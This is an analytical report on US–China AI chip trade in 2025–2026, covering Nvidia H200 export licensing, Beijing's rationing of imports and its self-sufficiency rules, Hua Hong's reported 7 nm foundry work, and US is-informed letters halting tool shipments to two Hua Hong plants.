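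In 2025 the second description was closer to the truth. CFR estimated Huawei's output at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power, even on deliberately generous assumptions, including that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026. Huawei's published plans also supported that description, since its chips for 2026 would have a lower TPP than the 910C. CFR suggested that SMIC might be struggling to make high-performance AI chips in quantity, and that TSMC might have made most of the earlier Ascend chips before the Sophgo channel closed. It attributed SMIC's difficulties to the controls on chipmaking tools. On that account, tool controls affect how fast China's foundries advance far more than a ban on finished chips does.

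The H20 episode also weakens the case for selling. Washington offered a chip that Chinese companies had been buying for billions of dollars a quarter, and Beijing's intervention cut sales to about $60 million. Chinese developers may well prefer Nvidia, but buying from it won't take revenue from Huawei if their government stops them. Beijing's ability to block purchases also weakens part of the critics' case, since chips it turns away give Chinese laboratories and the military no extra computing power. By the day BIS released its rule, the White House adviser David Sacks had said that China was "rejecting" the H200 as well, according to Roy (2026) in Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

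IFP's reasoning also depends on the shortage lasting. If Chinese plants could make more AI chips than Huawei and its rivals could readily sell, imports would compete with those companies' chips for orders. How soon that might happen depends on yields, memory supply and whether any foundry besides SMIC can make 7 nm chips in volume.

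## January to mid-March 2026: Beijing holds back H200 imports and favours Chinese chips

On 13 January 2026, the day BIS released its rule, Chinese officials called technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary. That week customs authorities also told customs agents that the chip was not permitted to enter China. Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* attributed both instructions to people briefed on the matter, one of whom said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons, and Reuters could not establish whether they meant to stop existing orders or only new ones. Two weeks later Beijing conditionally cleared three companies to buy more than 400,000 of the chips.

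### Two million chips on order

By the end of December, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, including about 100,000 GH200s, which combine the AI chip with an Nvidia central processor. It had asked TSMC to make more, and work was expected to start in the second quarter. Nvidia planned to ship the first 40,000 to 80,000 chips from stock by mid-February if Beijing agreed, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*.

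The two million were probably closer to requests for supply than to binding contracts, because other sources in late January and early February described customers who had not yet placed purchase orders. Buyers who expect rationing also have a reason to ask for more than they need.

Buyers still wanted the H200. Nvidia had set a price of around $27,000 a chip, or about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight. That was 25 per cent more than the 1.2 million yuan or so that an H20 module had cost, but it bought 6.7 times the processing power, so each unit of computing would cost less than a fifth as much. In December comparable grey-market modules sold for over 1.75 million yuan, about 17 per cent above Nvidia's price. After the customs instruction, a black-market server with eight H200s cost around $330,000, a premium of about 50 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly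 considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. Part of that increase reflects the greater risk of smuggling, but some buyers were evidently prepared to pay it.

In Reuters' *Nvidia considers increasing H200 chip output due to robust China demand*, Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital Partners, said the H200 had two to three times the computing performance of the most advanced Chinese-made accelerators. IFP calculated a much smaller lead of 32 per cent over Huawei's Ascend 910C, but it used theoretical processing power, and Chiou may have meant performance in actual use. Chiou also said cloud companies were placing large orders and lobbying Beijing to relax its restrictions because local plants could not make enough chips to meet demand.

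The government had reasons to weigh the purchase differently from the companies. A company that chose Huawei's chips over Nvidia's would bear the whole burden of training more slowly and rewriting its software, while much of the benefit, in better-tested Chinese chips, would go to other companies, including its competitors. So each company could reasonably prefer Nvidia even if all of them would gain in the long run from a strong Chinese supplier.

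ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed H200 sales, according to a South China Morning Post story that Reuters cited. Reuters' *China Imposes 50% Local Sourcing Rule for Chipmakers* (2025) puts the third and latest phase of the "Big Fund", through which the state invests in the chip industry, at 344 billion yuan ($49 billion). ByteDance's planned spending for the year would equal 29 per cent of that.

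### From a pause to a conditional yes

Chinese officials had held emergency meetings on the H200 within days of Trump's December announcement, where one proposal was to make companies buy a certain ratio of Chinese chips with each H200. By 8 January, Beijing had reportedly asked companies to pause H200 orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*, Fortune). The news site The Information said the pause was meant to give officials time to consider such a ratio, according to an AFP story in TechCentral.ie's *US allows Nvidia to send advanced AI chips to China with restrictions* (2026).

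On the same day, Bloomberg reported that China planned to approve some H200 imports that quarter for selected commercial uses. Bloomberg Law's version, *China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter* (2026), said officials would bar the chip from the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises. Tom's Hardware's *China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026, report claims* said Alibaba and ByteDance were each reportedly ready to order more than 200,000 of the chips.

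Meetings followed on 13 January. The Information reported that officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, and one of Reuters' sources said such exemptions were under discussion. But by 23 January regulators had given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance approval in principle to prepare purchases and discuss how many chips they needed. Regulators would also encourage the companies to buy some Chinese chips but had not set a number, according to *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by Advisor Perspectives.

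Reuters' *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* reported on 28 January that Beijing had approved the purchases, of more than 400,000 chips in total, during a visit to China by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Four people confirmed the approval and said other companies were queuing for later rounds. A fifth said the licences were too restrictive and customers were not yet turning them into orders. If the earlier report about Alibaba and ByteDance was right, the three companies together were approved for roughly as many chips as those two alone had wanted.

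Two days later Reuters' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips* named DeepSeek as a fourth buyer. It reported that the industry and commerce ministries had approved the purchases, while the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, was still deciding the conditions. Huang said on 29 January that Nvidia had not been told of any approval and believed China was still finalising the licence.

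Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from unnamed people, and the relevant ministries did not answer Reuters' questions. The decisions look erratic, but Beijing may have decided early to admit some H200s and kept them out while it settled the terms.

### The American review and the orders of mid-March

By then Washington was causing delays too. BIS could not approve a sale without review by the State, Defense and Energy departments. In early February the Financial Times reported that Commerce had finished its analysis but that State wanted tougher restrictions, to make it harder for China to use the chips against US security interests. Chinese customers were holding back orders until they knew whether they would get licences and on what terms. Reuters relayed the report in *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026) but could not verify it.

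Later that month the US government granted a licence, which Nvidia described in a stock exchange filing as covering "small amounts of H200 products to specific China-based customers". The Financial Times reported in February that Nvidia had halted production of H200s for China.

Huang was more optimistic on 17 March. "We've been licensed for many customers in China for H200," he told reporters in San Jose, adding that many had sent purchase orders and that Nvidia was restarting production, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). Reuters' *Chinese authorities approve Nvidia's H200 AI chip sales, source says* cited one source who said that Beijing had now approved many buyers as well. Another source, at a Chinese company, knew that Nvidia was accepting orders but could not say whether the government had given final approval. Semafor's *Nvidia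 restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia had not delivered any chips under the new policy.

| Quantity | H200s or equivalent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders for 2026 | more than 2,000,000 | Reuters, unnamed sources |
| US cap on sales to China | about 890,000 | CNAS estimate |
| Nvidia's stock in December | 700,000 | Reuters, unnamed sources |
| Beijing's January clearance for three companies | more than 400,000 | Reuters, unnamed sources |
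| China's own AI chip output in 2026 | about 390,000 | CNAS average of two forecasts |
| Deliveries by 17 March | none | Semafor |

Beijing's first clearance, for 400,000 chips, was less than half the estimated US cap, and Nvidia could have filled it from stock. So neither the cap nor TSMC's capacity was delaying those chips. They would still have added roughly as much AI computing power as Chinese companies could expect from domestic plants that year.

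### The self-sufficiency drive: published goals and private instructions

On 12 March, five days before Huang spoke, China's legislature approved the national plan for 2026 to 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, puts integrated circuits first in a list of technologies for which the state will use "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs. The government also promises to improve advanced manufacturing processes, speed up work on chipmaking equipment and materials, and develop high-performance AI chips and the basic software they need. It promises more state purchasing of Chinese innovations and an "independent, controllable" system of computing hardware and software.

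These are directions rather than measurable targets. The plan's 20 headline indicators include nursery places and forest cover, but none concerns chips. The section on integrated circuits does not name a process node, an output level or a market share for Chinese products. The only available source for such figures is press reports about instructions the government has not published.

In November 2025, Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* reported guidance that new data centres with any state money must use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators ordered projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide case by case on projects further along. The guidance covered the H200, which the United States still banned from export, because the chip was widely available on the grey market. Two sources described the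 policy but could not say whether it applied nationwide. If it did, it could affect much of the market. By Reuters' count, AI data centre projects had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and most Chinese data centres had received some.

Three people told Reuters in December 2025 that China also required companies seeking approval to build or expand a chip plant to show, through their procurement tenders, that at least half the equipment would be Chinese. Officials usually rejected applications that fell short, preferred a much higher share, and wanted it to reach 100 per cent eventually. They relaxed the requirement for advanced production lines, where Chinese toolmakers could not yet supply everything.

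Because of that exception, the 50 per cent rule affects 7 nm plants less than older ones, but it can still help them indirectly. Selling more etching machines to ordinary plants gives a toolmaker money and experience for harder work. Two sources said Naura, China's largest chip equipment group, was testing its etching tools on one of SMIC's 7 nm lines after using them successfully at 14 nm. One of them said the rule had sped up the company's progress. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein Research, said lithography remained the main exception to the industry's gains.

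US controls helped to create this market. A former Naura employee told Reuters that Chinese plants such as SMIC's had preferred American equipment and hardly gave local suppliers a chance until the 2023 restrictions left them no choice. Supporters of H200 sales similarly argue that a US ban on AI chips hands customers to Chinese suppliers. But the new tool rule applies even to equipment that foreign companies may still sell, so for tools, at least, Beijing now reserves part of the market for domestic suppliers even without a US ban.

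Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, published in February 2026, cited two people as saying that China wanted to raise output from fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers to 100,000 within one to two years. These figures are presumably monthly, the usual measure. One of the two people added a goal of another 500,000 by 2030, which would bring the total to about 30 times the starting level. Nikkei Asia's sources counted processes at the 7 nm or even 5 nm performance level as advanced, and named Hua Hong among the companies that officials had pressed to help. An executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC doubted that Chinese plants could expand very quickly under the equipment restrictions.

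Two people told Nikkei Asia that central and local governments also helped decide how much of the existing manufacturing capacity each chip designer received. Huawei got the most, followed by companies such as Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. Governments rarely need to ration capacity unless demand exceeds it, so this supports the view that Chinese AI chipmakers were short of manufacturing capacity rather than customers.

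In May, Semafor's *China increases silicon wafer targets in global chip race* (2026) cited a Nikkei report that China also wanted domestic companies to make more than 70 per cent of the advanced silicon wafers its chip industry uses.

### Protection, security or leverage

Reuters gave three possible explanations in January: Beijing wanted a ban to help Chinese chip companies flourish, was still considering restrictions, or was using the chip as a bargaining tactic. Security concerns, which Bloomberg's sources mentioned, are another.

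Protection of domestic chipmakers explains why Beijing treated the H20 and the H200 differently, which the other explanations do not. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 until sales almost stopped, then conditionally admitted the H200. By the end of 2025 Chinese companies had chips that rivalled the H20 but nothing equal to the H200, so a government that wanted to shelter its own producers would keep out the H20 and ration the H200. The proposed purchase ratio and the data centre guidance also fit this explanation.

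Chinese AI chipmakers could already sell what they made in early 2026, so imports would have taken few sales from them then. Protection makes more sense as preparation for later years. If advanced output grew fivefold, the new plants would need many more customers, and those customers would need software that ran on Chinese chips. Companies that spent 2026 building their systems around the H200 would be harder to win over. There were signs that some could manage without it. On 14 January the start-up Zhipu said it had trained a new image generator entirely on Huawei chips, but the H200 was still considered far more efficient for training large models.

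The list of barred users is consistent with worries about spying or sabotage. In 2023 Beijing had banned products of the US memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure, and in 2025 it discouraged technology companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips over security concerns. Yet it cleared the H200 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, whose services handle the data of hundreds of millions of Chinese people. That would have been odd if officials had thought the chip was likely to contain a backdoor. Such a fear would also not be a reason to make buyers take Chinese chips as well.

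A different security concern, that Washington might cut off the supply, fits better. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, an account of the Chinese debate by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, describes a worry that the H200 would make China's AI development dependent on a foreign supply that the United States could restrict at will. After Washington's reversals on the H20 and its February review of the H200, a buyer might well take the chips while they were available but avoid depending on them. This concern leads to much the same policies as a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers, so the two motives are hard to tell apart.

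The main evidence that Beijing was seeking leverage is that President Trump was due to visit in April and that officials could reverse an unexplained, unpublished instruction without embarrassment. Beijing's refusal of the H20 had also been followed by a better American offer, whether or not Beijing planned it that way. But Beijing gave the conditional clearance in January, well before the visit, and Reuters connected it with the needs of China's internet companies rather than with any American concession. The data centre guidance is even harder to explain as a bargaining tactic, because it led some developers to suspend projects and made others remove chips they had already installed. Bargaining may explain the vagueness and timing of the January instructions, but it is a poor explanation for the broader preference for Chinese products.

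The conditions that the NDRC was drafting would be better evidence of Beijing's priorities than the number of chips it cleared. A purchase ratio, in particular, could limit imports without a formal quota. If companies had to match each H200 with the same amount of Chinese computing power, domestic output equivalent to 390,000 H200s would allow about 390,000 imports in 2026, and the allowance would rise only as fast as Chinese plants could expand.

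## March 2026: the reports that Hua Hong was preparing 7 nm production

On 16 March 2026, the day before Huang said that Nvidia was restarting H200 production, Reuters reported that a second Chinese foundry, after SMIC, was getting ready to make 7 nm chips. Four people said that Hua Hong Group had developed the technology and that its foundry business, Huali Microelectronics, was preparing to use it at a plant in Shanghai. They declined to be named because the information was not meant to be public.

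### What the sources told Reuters

The story contains several claims, and the more specific ones generally have fewer people behind them.

| Claim | People behind it |
|---|---|
| Huali is preparing a 7 nm process at its plant in Shanghai | Four |
| Huawei has collaborated on it | Three |
| Huali plans a capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and more later | Two |
| Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips, is using the line for a tape-out | One |
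| The work began at Huali's Fab 6 in 2025, with help from Chinese toolmakers including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier | One, described as a separate source |

The number of sources is only a rough guide to reliability, since all four people may have heard the same thing from one colleague. The reports have some support from Nikkei Asia, whose sources, also anonymous, had said a month earlier that Hua Hong was among the companies Chinese officials were pressing to help expand advanced production.

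Reuters could not determine how Hua Hong had achieved the process, how efficiently it worked or which major equipment suppliers were involved. Efficiency matters most for judging the claim, because a foundry can have a 7 nm process that produces too few working chips per wafer to be commercially useful. Outsiders learned about SMIC's process by buying Huawei phones and cutting open the chips, but in March 2026 there was no known product from Huali's line to examine.

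Some coverage went further than Reuters, which described Hua Hong as still preparing for 7 nm production. The headline in heise online said the company was reportedly starting it. The tape-out is a better guide to the stage the project had reached. In a tape-out, a designer sends the foundry a finished design to be made as a prototype. The foundry then produces the masks, processes the wafers and returns chips for testing, and the designer often has to correct faults and repeat the process. Huali's older products take two to three months to make, Hua Hong Semiconductor (2026) told the Shanghai Stock Exchange, and 7 nm wafers need many more steps. If Biren sent its design in around March, it was unlikely to have chips to test before the summer, which left little time for a second attempt before the end of the year.

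Hua Hong Group, Huali, Hua Hong Semiconductor, Huawei, Biren and SiCarrier did not respond to Reuters. ASML, whose machines SMIC uses for its 7 nm chips, said it did not comment on deliveries. Shares in Hua Hong Semiconductor rose 12 per cent that day, although the 7 nm plans probably belonged to a different company.

### Who owns Fab 6

The Shanghai city government owns Hua Hong Group through its state-assets regulator. The group controls Hua Hong Semiconductor, a foundry listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, although it owned only about 20 per cent of the shares at the end of 2025, according to Hua Hong Semiconductor's revised report on the Huali purchase (2026). The group separately controlled Huali, a sister company of Hua Hong Semiconductor.

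Reuters reported that the 7 nm work followed a December 2025 announcement that Hua Hong Semiconductor would buy a controlling stake in Huali and raise 7.56 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) for technological upgrades and research there. The company's filings suggest that its investors would not own the 7 nm line or pay for it, although the Reuters report could easily give the opposite impression.

The confusion arises because two manufacturing companies are called Huali. Shanghai Huali Microelectronics, founded in 2010, runs a plant at 568 Gaosi Road that makes older chips. Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing used to be its subsidiary. In June 2025 the shareholders of Huali Microelectronics agreed to divide it in two, and completed the split on 21 August. The original company kept the Gaosi Road plant, and a new company took over the shareholdings in other firms, according to the notes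 to Hua Hong Semiconductor's pro forma accounts (2026). Eight days later, Hua Hong Semiconductor's board approved the purchase of the original company only.

Press reports at the time identified the plant for sale as Fab 5. The Standard's *Hua Hong's A shares to halt trading on sister foundry purchase bid* cited an exchange filing for this, and Caixin Global's *China's No. 2 Chip Foundry to Absorb Chipmaking Sibling in State-Backed Consolidation* (2025) also described Huali Microelectronics as the operator of Fab 5. Both listed 28 nm among the plant's processes. The later filings list no process more advanced than 40 nm and put the plant's capacity at 38,000 wafers a month.

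The exchange asked Hua Hong Semiconductor whether its parent would still own any competing foundries after the deal. The company replied that it would make chips at 40 nm and above, mostly specialised ones such as power and memory chips, while another business in the group, which it called only "Company A", would make logic chips below 40 nm. Fab 6 makes 28 nm and 22 nm chips, so if that answer was correct, the fab is almost certainly staying with the parent and not part of the purchase.

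Company A may well be the new company from the split. According to the reply, Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing is a foundry business, and only Company A and its subsidiaries would do foundry work outside the listed company. That makes Huali Integrated Circuit a subsidiary of Company A, as one would expect if the new company had inherited it. Hua Hong Semiconductor kept 2.5 per cent of the new company. If the new company holds Fab 6, the investors who pushed up the shares in March own at most a small indirect stake in the plant. They may have been betting that the group would later sell it to the listed company, or that orders at older nodes would follow.

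An earlier promise, rather than 7 nm production, explains the purchase of Huali Microelectronics. When Hua Hong Semiconductor listed its shares in Shanghai, Hua Hong Group promised to transfer Huali Microelectronics to it within three years, because the two companies competed at 65/55 nm and 40 nm. The parties settled the terms on 31 December 2025, and Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Update Announcement on (1) Major and Connected Transaction* (2025) sets them out. The listed company would issue new shares worth 8.27 billion yuan for the 97.5 per cent of Huali Microelectronics it did not already own. The sellers were Hua Hong Group, two Shanghai investment funds and the second phase of the national Big Fund.

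The company planned to raise the further 7.56 billion yuan from other investors and gave the exchange an itemised list of how it would use the money.

| Use | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| New production line for image sensors | 2.53 |
| Replacing and upgrading equipment at the existing plant | 0.77 |
| Equipment and licensed designs for a power-management process | 0.56 |
| Repaying debt | 0.68 |
| Working capital and advisers' fees | 3.02 |

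None of this is for 7 nm. The working capital is the vaguest item, but the company reserved it for itself and its wholly owned subsidiaries, which excludes Company A. Some money will reach the other side of the group indirectly. Huali Integrated Circuit currently performs back-side illumination, one step in making Huali Microelectronics' better image sensors. The new line will bring that step in-house, partly with machines bought from Huali Integrated Circuit that originally cost 559 million yuan. If Huali Integrated Circuit runs Fab 6, it will receive some cash and presumably gain some floor space. Both would be useful for a 7 nm line, though the cash would be small compared with the line's cost.

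Hua Hong Semiconductor's shareholders approved the purchase in February 2026. By mid-September the company had issued the shares to the sellers (Chen, 2026, *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*, Digitimes). The company, now called Hua Hong Grace, completed the fundraising by issuing 59 million new shares at 128.06 yuan each, which raised the full 7.56 billion yuan. It registered them on 3 December (Hua Hong Grace, 2026).

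Keeping Fab 6 outside the listed company makes the project harder to follow. A listed company has to publish its capacity, spending and main risks, but Hua Hong Group does not have to do this for Company A, which the filing does not name. The best evidence on whether the 7 nm line is growing will probably continue to come from unnamed people, customers' products and US officials.

### The step from 28 nm to 7 nm

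Fab 6 was the most advanced of the group's seven plants, but its 28 nm and 22 nm processes were far behind 7 nm. Foundries' 22 nm processes are mostly shrunken versions of 28 nm. Huali's website listed no processes from the next two generations, 16 or 14 nm and 10 nm, though the company may have worked on them without selling them. SMIC put a 14 nm process into production in 2019, before it moved to 7 nm.

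A 7 nm chip needs a different kind of transistor from a 28 nm chip. At 28 nm a transistor is flat. Current runs through a channel in the surface of the silicon, and an electrode above it, the gate, turns the current on and off. As engineers shorten the channel, the gate loses control of the silicon further down, and current leaks through even when the transistor is supposed to be off. From 16 or 14 nm onwards, foundries solved this with a design called the FinFET, in which the channel stands up as a thin fin and the gate wraps around three of its sides. Unlike a 28 nm plant, a plant making FinFETs has to etch billions of these fins to nearly the same width and height, then coat their vertical sides evenly.

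Printing becomes harder too. The finest wires in a typical 28 nm process are about 90 nm apart, which an immersion machine can print in one exposure. At 7 nm the wires need double patterning, and the fins, which are only about 30 nm apart, need quadruple patterning. Huali would have to learn both techniques and use them repeatedly on the same wafer without misaligning the layers.

Hua Hong Semiconductor gave the exchange a similar account of the difficulty. It wrote that going below 40 nm requires simultaneous advances in film deposition, etching and lithography, and that a plant's process generation is fixed when the owner decides to build it. The company had reason to stress the gap because it wanted to show that Company A was not a competitor. Its claim that a plant's generation is fixed is too strong if Reuters is right, since Fab 6 would be moving from one generation to another. An owner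 can refit a plant, but this requires different machines.

The main technical unknown is which machines Huali had. A 28 nm line already uses immersion lithography for its finest layers, so Fab 6 probably had some of ASML's scanners before the 7 nm work began. heise online thought that Hua Hong might be using older ASML machines, because China's own lithography tools were suitable only down to about 28 nm. It also thought the company could plausibly be adopting SMIC's process, which would have saved years of experiments. But Reuters' sources did not mention SMIC, and SMIC would be helping a competitor by sharing its process.

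If Huali is using lithography scanners it already owned, it did not need more of them to start 7 nm production. But each 7 nm wafer goes through the scanners many more times than a 28 nm wafer. If, for illustration, a 7 nm wafer needs 30 immersion exposures and a 28 nm wafer needs 10, a thousand 7 nm wafers take as much scanner time as three thousand 28 nm wafers. Huali could fit a small 7 nm line into its existing plant by making fewer older products, but it would need more scanners for a large one.

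The US licence requirement of October 2022 covers supplies to Chinese plants that make FinFET logic chips or logic chips at 16/14 nm or below. It does not cover plants that make only 28 nm and 22 nm chips, though some tools are controlled wherever in China they go. Huali could therefore have legally bought many American etching and deposition machines for Fab 6 while suppliers believed it made only these older chips. Suppliers would need a licence once they knew about the 7 nm line, and they could hardly have missed it after the Reuters story.

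The group was already preparing for shortages. At the end of 2025 Huali Microelectronics held 299 million yuan of spare parts, which Hua Hong Semiconductor told the exchange it had deliberately stocked in case supplies were cut off. Those parts were for Fab 5, whose chips are well below the American thresholds. The group was probably at least as careful at Fab 6.

### Why Huawei would want a second foundry

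Three people confirmed Huawei's collaboration, but the story doesn't describe Huawei's role. Huawei could have been a future customer supplying test designs, a partner with engineers in the plant, or only the backer of a toolmaker. The first two seem the most useful to Huali, because Huawei has designed chips for each of SMIC's 7 nm processes and knows which features cause trouble. Huawei reportedly also operates its own chip plants, some of them with SMIC, according to heise online.

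Huawei's reasons are clearer. It depends on SMIC for both its phone processors and its AI chips, which need the same kind of production line. According to Nikkei Asia, Huawei already had the largest share of China's advanced capacity, and it could not take much more without depriving other chip designers that Beijing also wants to support.

A second foundry also gives Huawei access to machines it could not otherwise use. Chinese companies cannot freely buy more of ASML's better scanners, so China has a fixed stock spread over many plants, and SMIC can use only the ones it owns. If Huali learns to make 7 nm chips with the scanners in Fab 6, China's total capacity for advanced chips grows without new exports from ASML. The gain is limited because the machines still need parts and maintenance.

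Relying on one supplier is also a risk for Huawei. It lost TSMC in 2020, when the United States widened its foreign direct product rule, and SMIC has since been its only known Chinese source of advanced chips. A fire, a dispute or new sanctions at SMIC would affect nearly everything Huawei sells. The partnership is risky for Huali too, because the 2020 rule would also apply to the chips it makes for Huawei. A foundry that wants to stay on good terms with its American suppliers therefore has reason to avoid the company. Hua Hong Group, or its owner, apparently decided that the business was worth the risk.

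### Why Biren needs one

Biren had fewer choices than Huawei. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2023, and it lost access to TSMC shortly afterwards. Other foreign foundries with advanced processes also depend on American equipment, so Biren needed a foundry in China. SMIC's capacity was scarce, and Nikkei Asia's sources did not mention Biren among the companies receiving the most. Beijing's guidance that state-funded data centres should use only Chinese AI chips gave Biren potential customers, but it still needed a foundry to make the chips.

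Chip designers work from a design kit, a package of rules and tested components that the foundry issues for each process, so a layout drawn for TSMC's 7 nm process will not work at Huali. Biren's engineers would have to redraw and recheck much of the chip. That normally takes many months for a large AI processor, so Biren must have had at least a draft of Huali's design kit well before March 2026.

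Biren's AI chips compete with Huawei's. If the single source was right about the tape-out, the line was open to at least one of Huawei's rivals, which fits a shared national resource better than a private Huawei plant. But a prototype takes only a handful of wafers, so the tape-out doesn't show who would get the few thousand wafers a month. Huawei would have a strong claim to them if it had helped develop the process. heise online expected the early output to be enough mainly for small production runs, possibly of AI chips.

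### What the H200 decision could and could not have caused

Reuters noted that the development came after Washington had eased its controls on Nvidia's chips. The story appeared 14 weeks after Trump's H200 announcement and nine weeks after BIS released its rule. Someone who read only the headlines might think that Beijing had responded to the American offer with its own chip plant, or that the offer had failed to prevent one.

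The dates rule out the first reading. Only fourteen weeks separated Trump's announcement from the reports, about the time one batch of wafers takes to go through a plant like Fab 5. Engineers developing a new process have to make a batch, measure what went wrong and change the recipe, usually dozens of times. Even though they can run some batches in parallel and hurry others, nobody could get from a decision in December to a process ready for customers' designs in March. The redesign that Biren needed also points to 2025. So does the account of Reuters' separate source, who said that Huali started its research and SiCarrier tested its equipment in Shenzhen "last year", though this is only one person and the phrase could in theory include the three weeks after Trump spoke.

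The Huali purchase wasn't a response to the H200 decision either. It was announced in December, three weeks after Trump's announcement, but the board had approved it in August, and it concerned a different plant.

The reason for the project is less clear. Reuters gave no month for the start of Huali's work, so it could have begun before, during or after the halt in H20 sales between April and July 2025. Older US restrictions are at least as likely a cause. By the end of 2024 the United States had cut off Huawei and Biren from TSMC, restricted the tools that SMIC could buy and controlled high-bandwidth memory. Chinese officials and executives already had enough reason to want a second 7 nm foundry without another American decision. If US policy encouraged the project, it did so through these restrictions, which had built up over years.

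The H200 decision could still affect whether Huali expands production beyond the first few thousand wafers. Two of Reuters' sources said the line would start small, with the goal of expanding later, and that expansion depends partly on orders. If ByteDance and Alibaba can buy all the H200s they want, Biren may sell fewer chips and order fewer wafers. Supporters of the H200 sales expect this kind of effect. If Beijing rations the imports or ties them to purchases of Chinese chips, as officials had discussed, Huali's customers would be largely protected, and a purchase requirement might even increase their orders. In March, the supporters' argument could not yet be fairly tested because Nvidia had not delivered any H200s under the new policy.

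Hua Hong's 7 nm work may also have influenced the Chinese government's decision in January about how many H200s to admit. Hua Hong Group is a state company, so some officials in Shanghai, and probably in Beijing, would have known about the work by then. A government that expects a second advanced foundry by the end of the year has more reason to keep customers for it. There is no direct evidence that officials considered this, but it fits a policy of admitting several hundred thousand H200s to cover the immediate shortage without giving Nvidia the open market it wanted.

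## April to December 2026: the US halts tool shipments to two Hua Hong plants

About five weeks after the first reports of Hua Hong's 7 nm work, the US Commerce Department ordered several toolmakers to halt certain shipments to two of the group's plants. Freifeld first reported the order for Reuters on 28 April 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter. They said the department had sent letters to at least a handful of companies the week before, and they believed the recipients included Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, the leading US makers of chipmaking tools. The three companies did not respond to Reuters and the department declined to comment, so the exact terms are not public.

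### What the letters restrict

The letters covered tools and other materials for two plants that US officials thought might make China's most advanced chips. One was Fab 6, the site of Huali's reported 7 nm line. The other, 8a, does not appear on Huali's website, and sources believed it was still under construction. According to *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, it was unclear whether other American manufacturers had received letters or whether the order covered more Hua Hong plants.

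Other sources told Reuters that Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. The March report had described Huawei only as a collaborator. If the later sources were right, Huawei also planned to be a customer, and the new line would make AI chips, the main target of US controls.

One source said suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a plant that was under construction or refitting for more advanced chips. Those descriptions match 8a and Fab 6. Huali wanted its first 7 nm capacity by the end of 2026, so by April it had probably received or ordered much of the equipment for that stage. The letters could still delay remaining deliveries and spare parts, but they were a bigger threat to 8a and to any later expansion at Fab 6.

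On the day of the report, Lam's shares closed 3.1 per cent lower, KLA's 4.7 per cent and Applied Materials' 5.8 per cent. These falls are a poor guide to the damage investors expected, because Lam's shares fell least even though it relied more on China than Applied Materials, whose shares fell most. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026) put China's share of recent quarterly revenue at about 35 per cent for Lam and 30 per cent for Applied Materials.

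### How an is-informed letter works

US export regulations allow BIS to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular export because the risk that the item will be used for a restricted purpose is too high. This takes effect as soon as BIS informs the company, which is why the notice is called an "is informed" letter. The requirement can cover items that aren't on any control list.

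The letters' main effect at Fab 6 was to stop suppliers from arguing that the October 2022 rule didn't apply to them. The rule already covered the plant if its suppliers knew about the 7 nm line. But Huali's website still listed only older processes there, and the 7 nm reports came from anonymous sources. Before receiving a letter naming the plant, a supplier could have argued that a press story was not knowledge, or that its machine was meant for the older production line.

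A BIS letter applies only to the company that receives it, while the agency's published rules apply to every exporter. Officials can issue a letter much faster than a rule and withdraw it without telling the public, and competitors may not know it exists. The restrictions in the 2022 letters to Nvidia and the toolmakers later became general rules, but Freifeld noted that the Trump administration had used such letters fairly often without always turning them into regulations. Coverage of tool policy up to early December 2026 doesn't mention a published rule extending the Hua Hong restrictions to other suppliers.

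BIS could have put Hua Hong on the Entity List instead, which would have applied to all suppliers and all the group's plants. According to FDD, neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under trade sanctions in April, although in November 2025 the Pentagon had reportedly considered adding Hua Hong to its list of Chinese military companies. The letters left suppliers free to sell to the group's older plants. They were also less public, which may have mattered because President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, though no official has given that as the reason.

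The letters legally impose a licence requirement, although FDD described them as a ban, and it is not known how BIS will judge the applications. A licence requirement can still allow shipments. SMIC's suppliers, for example, went on obtaining licences for months after the US added SMIC to the Entity List.

Restricting individual plants also creates a loophole, because Chinese chipmakers may still be able to obtain advanced tools for their outdated plants, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. Hua Hong has several older plants that can lawfully order etching machines. Moving one of these machines to Fab 6 would break US rules, but American officials would struggle to detect it.

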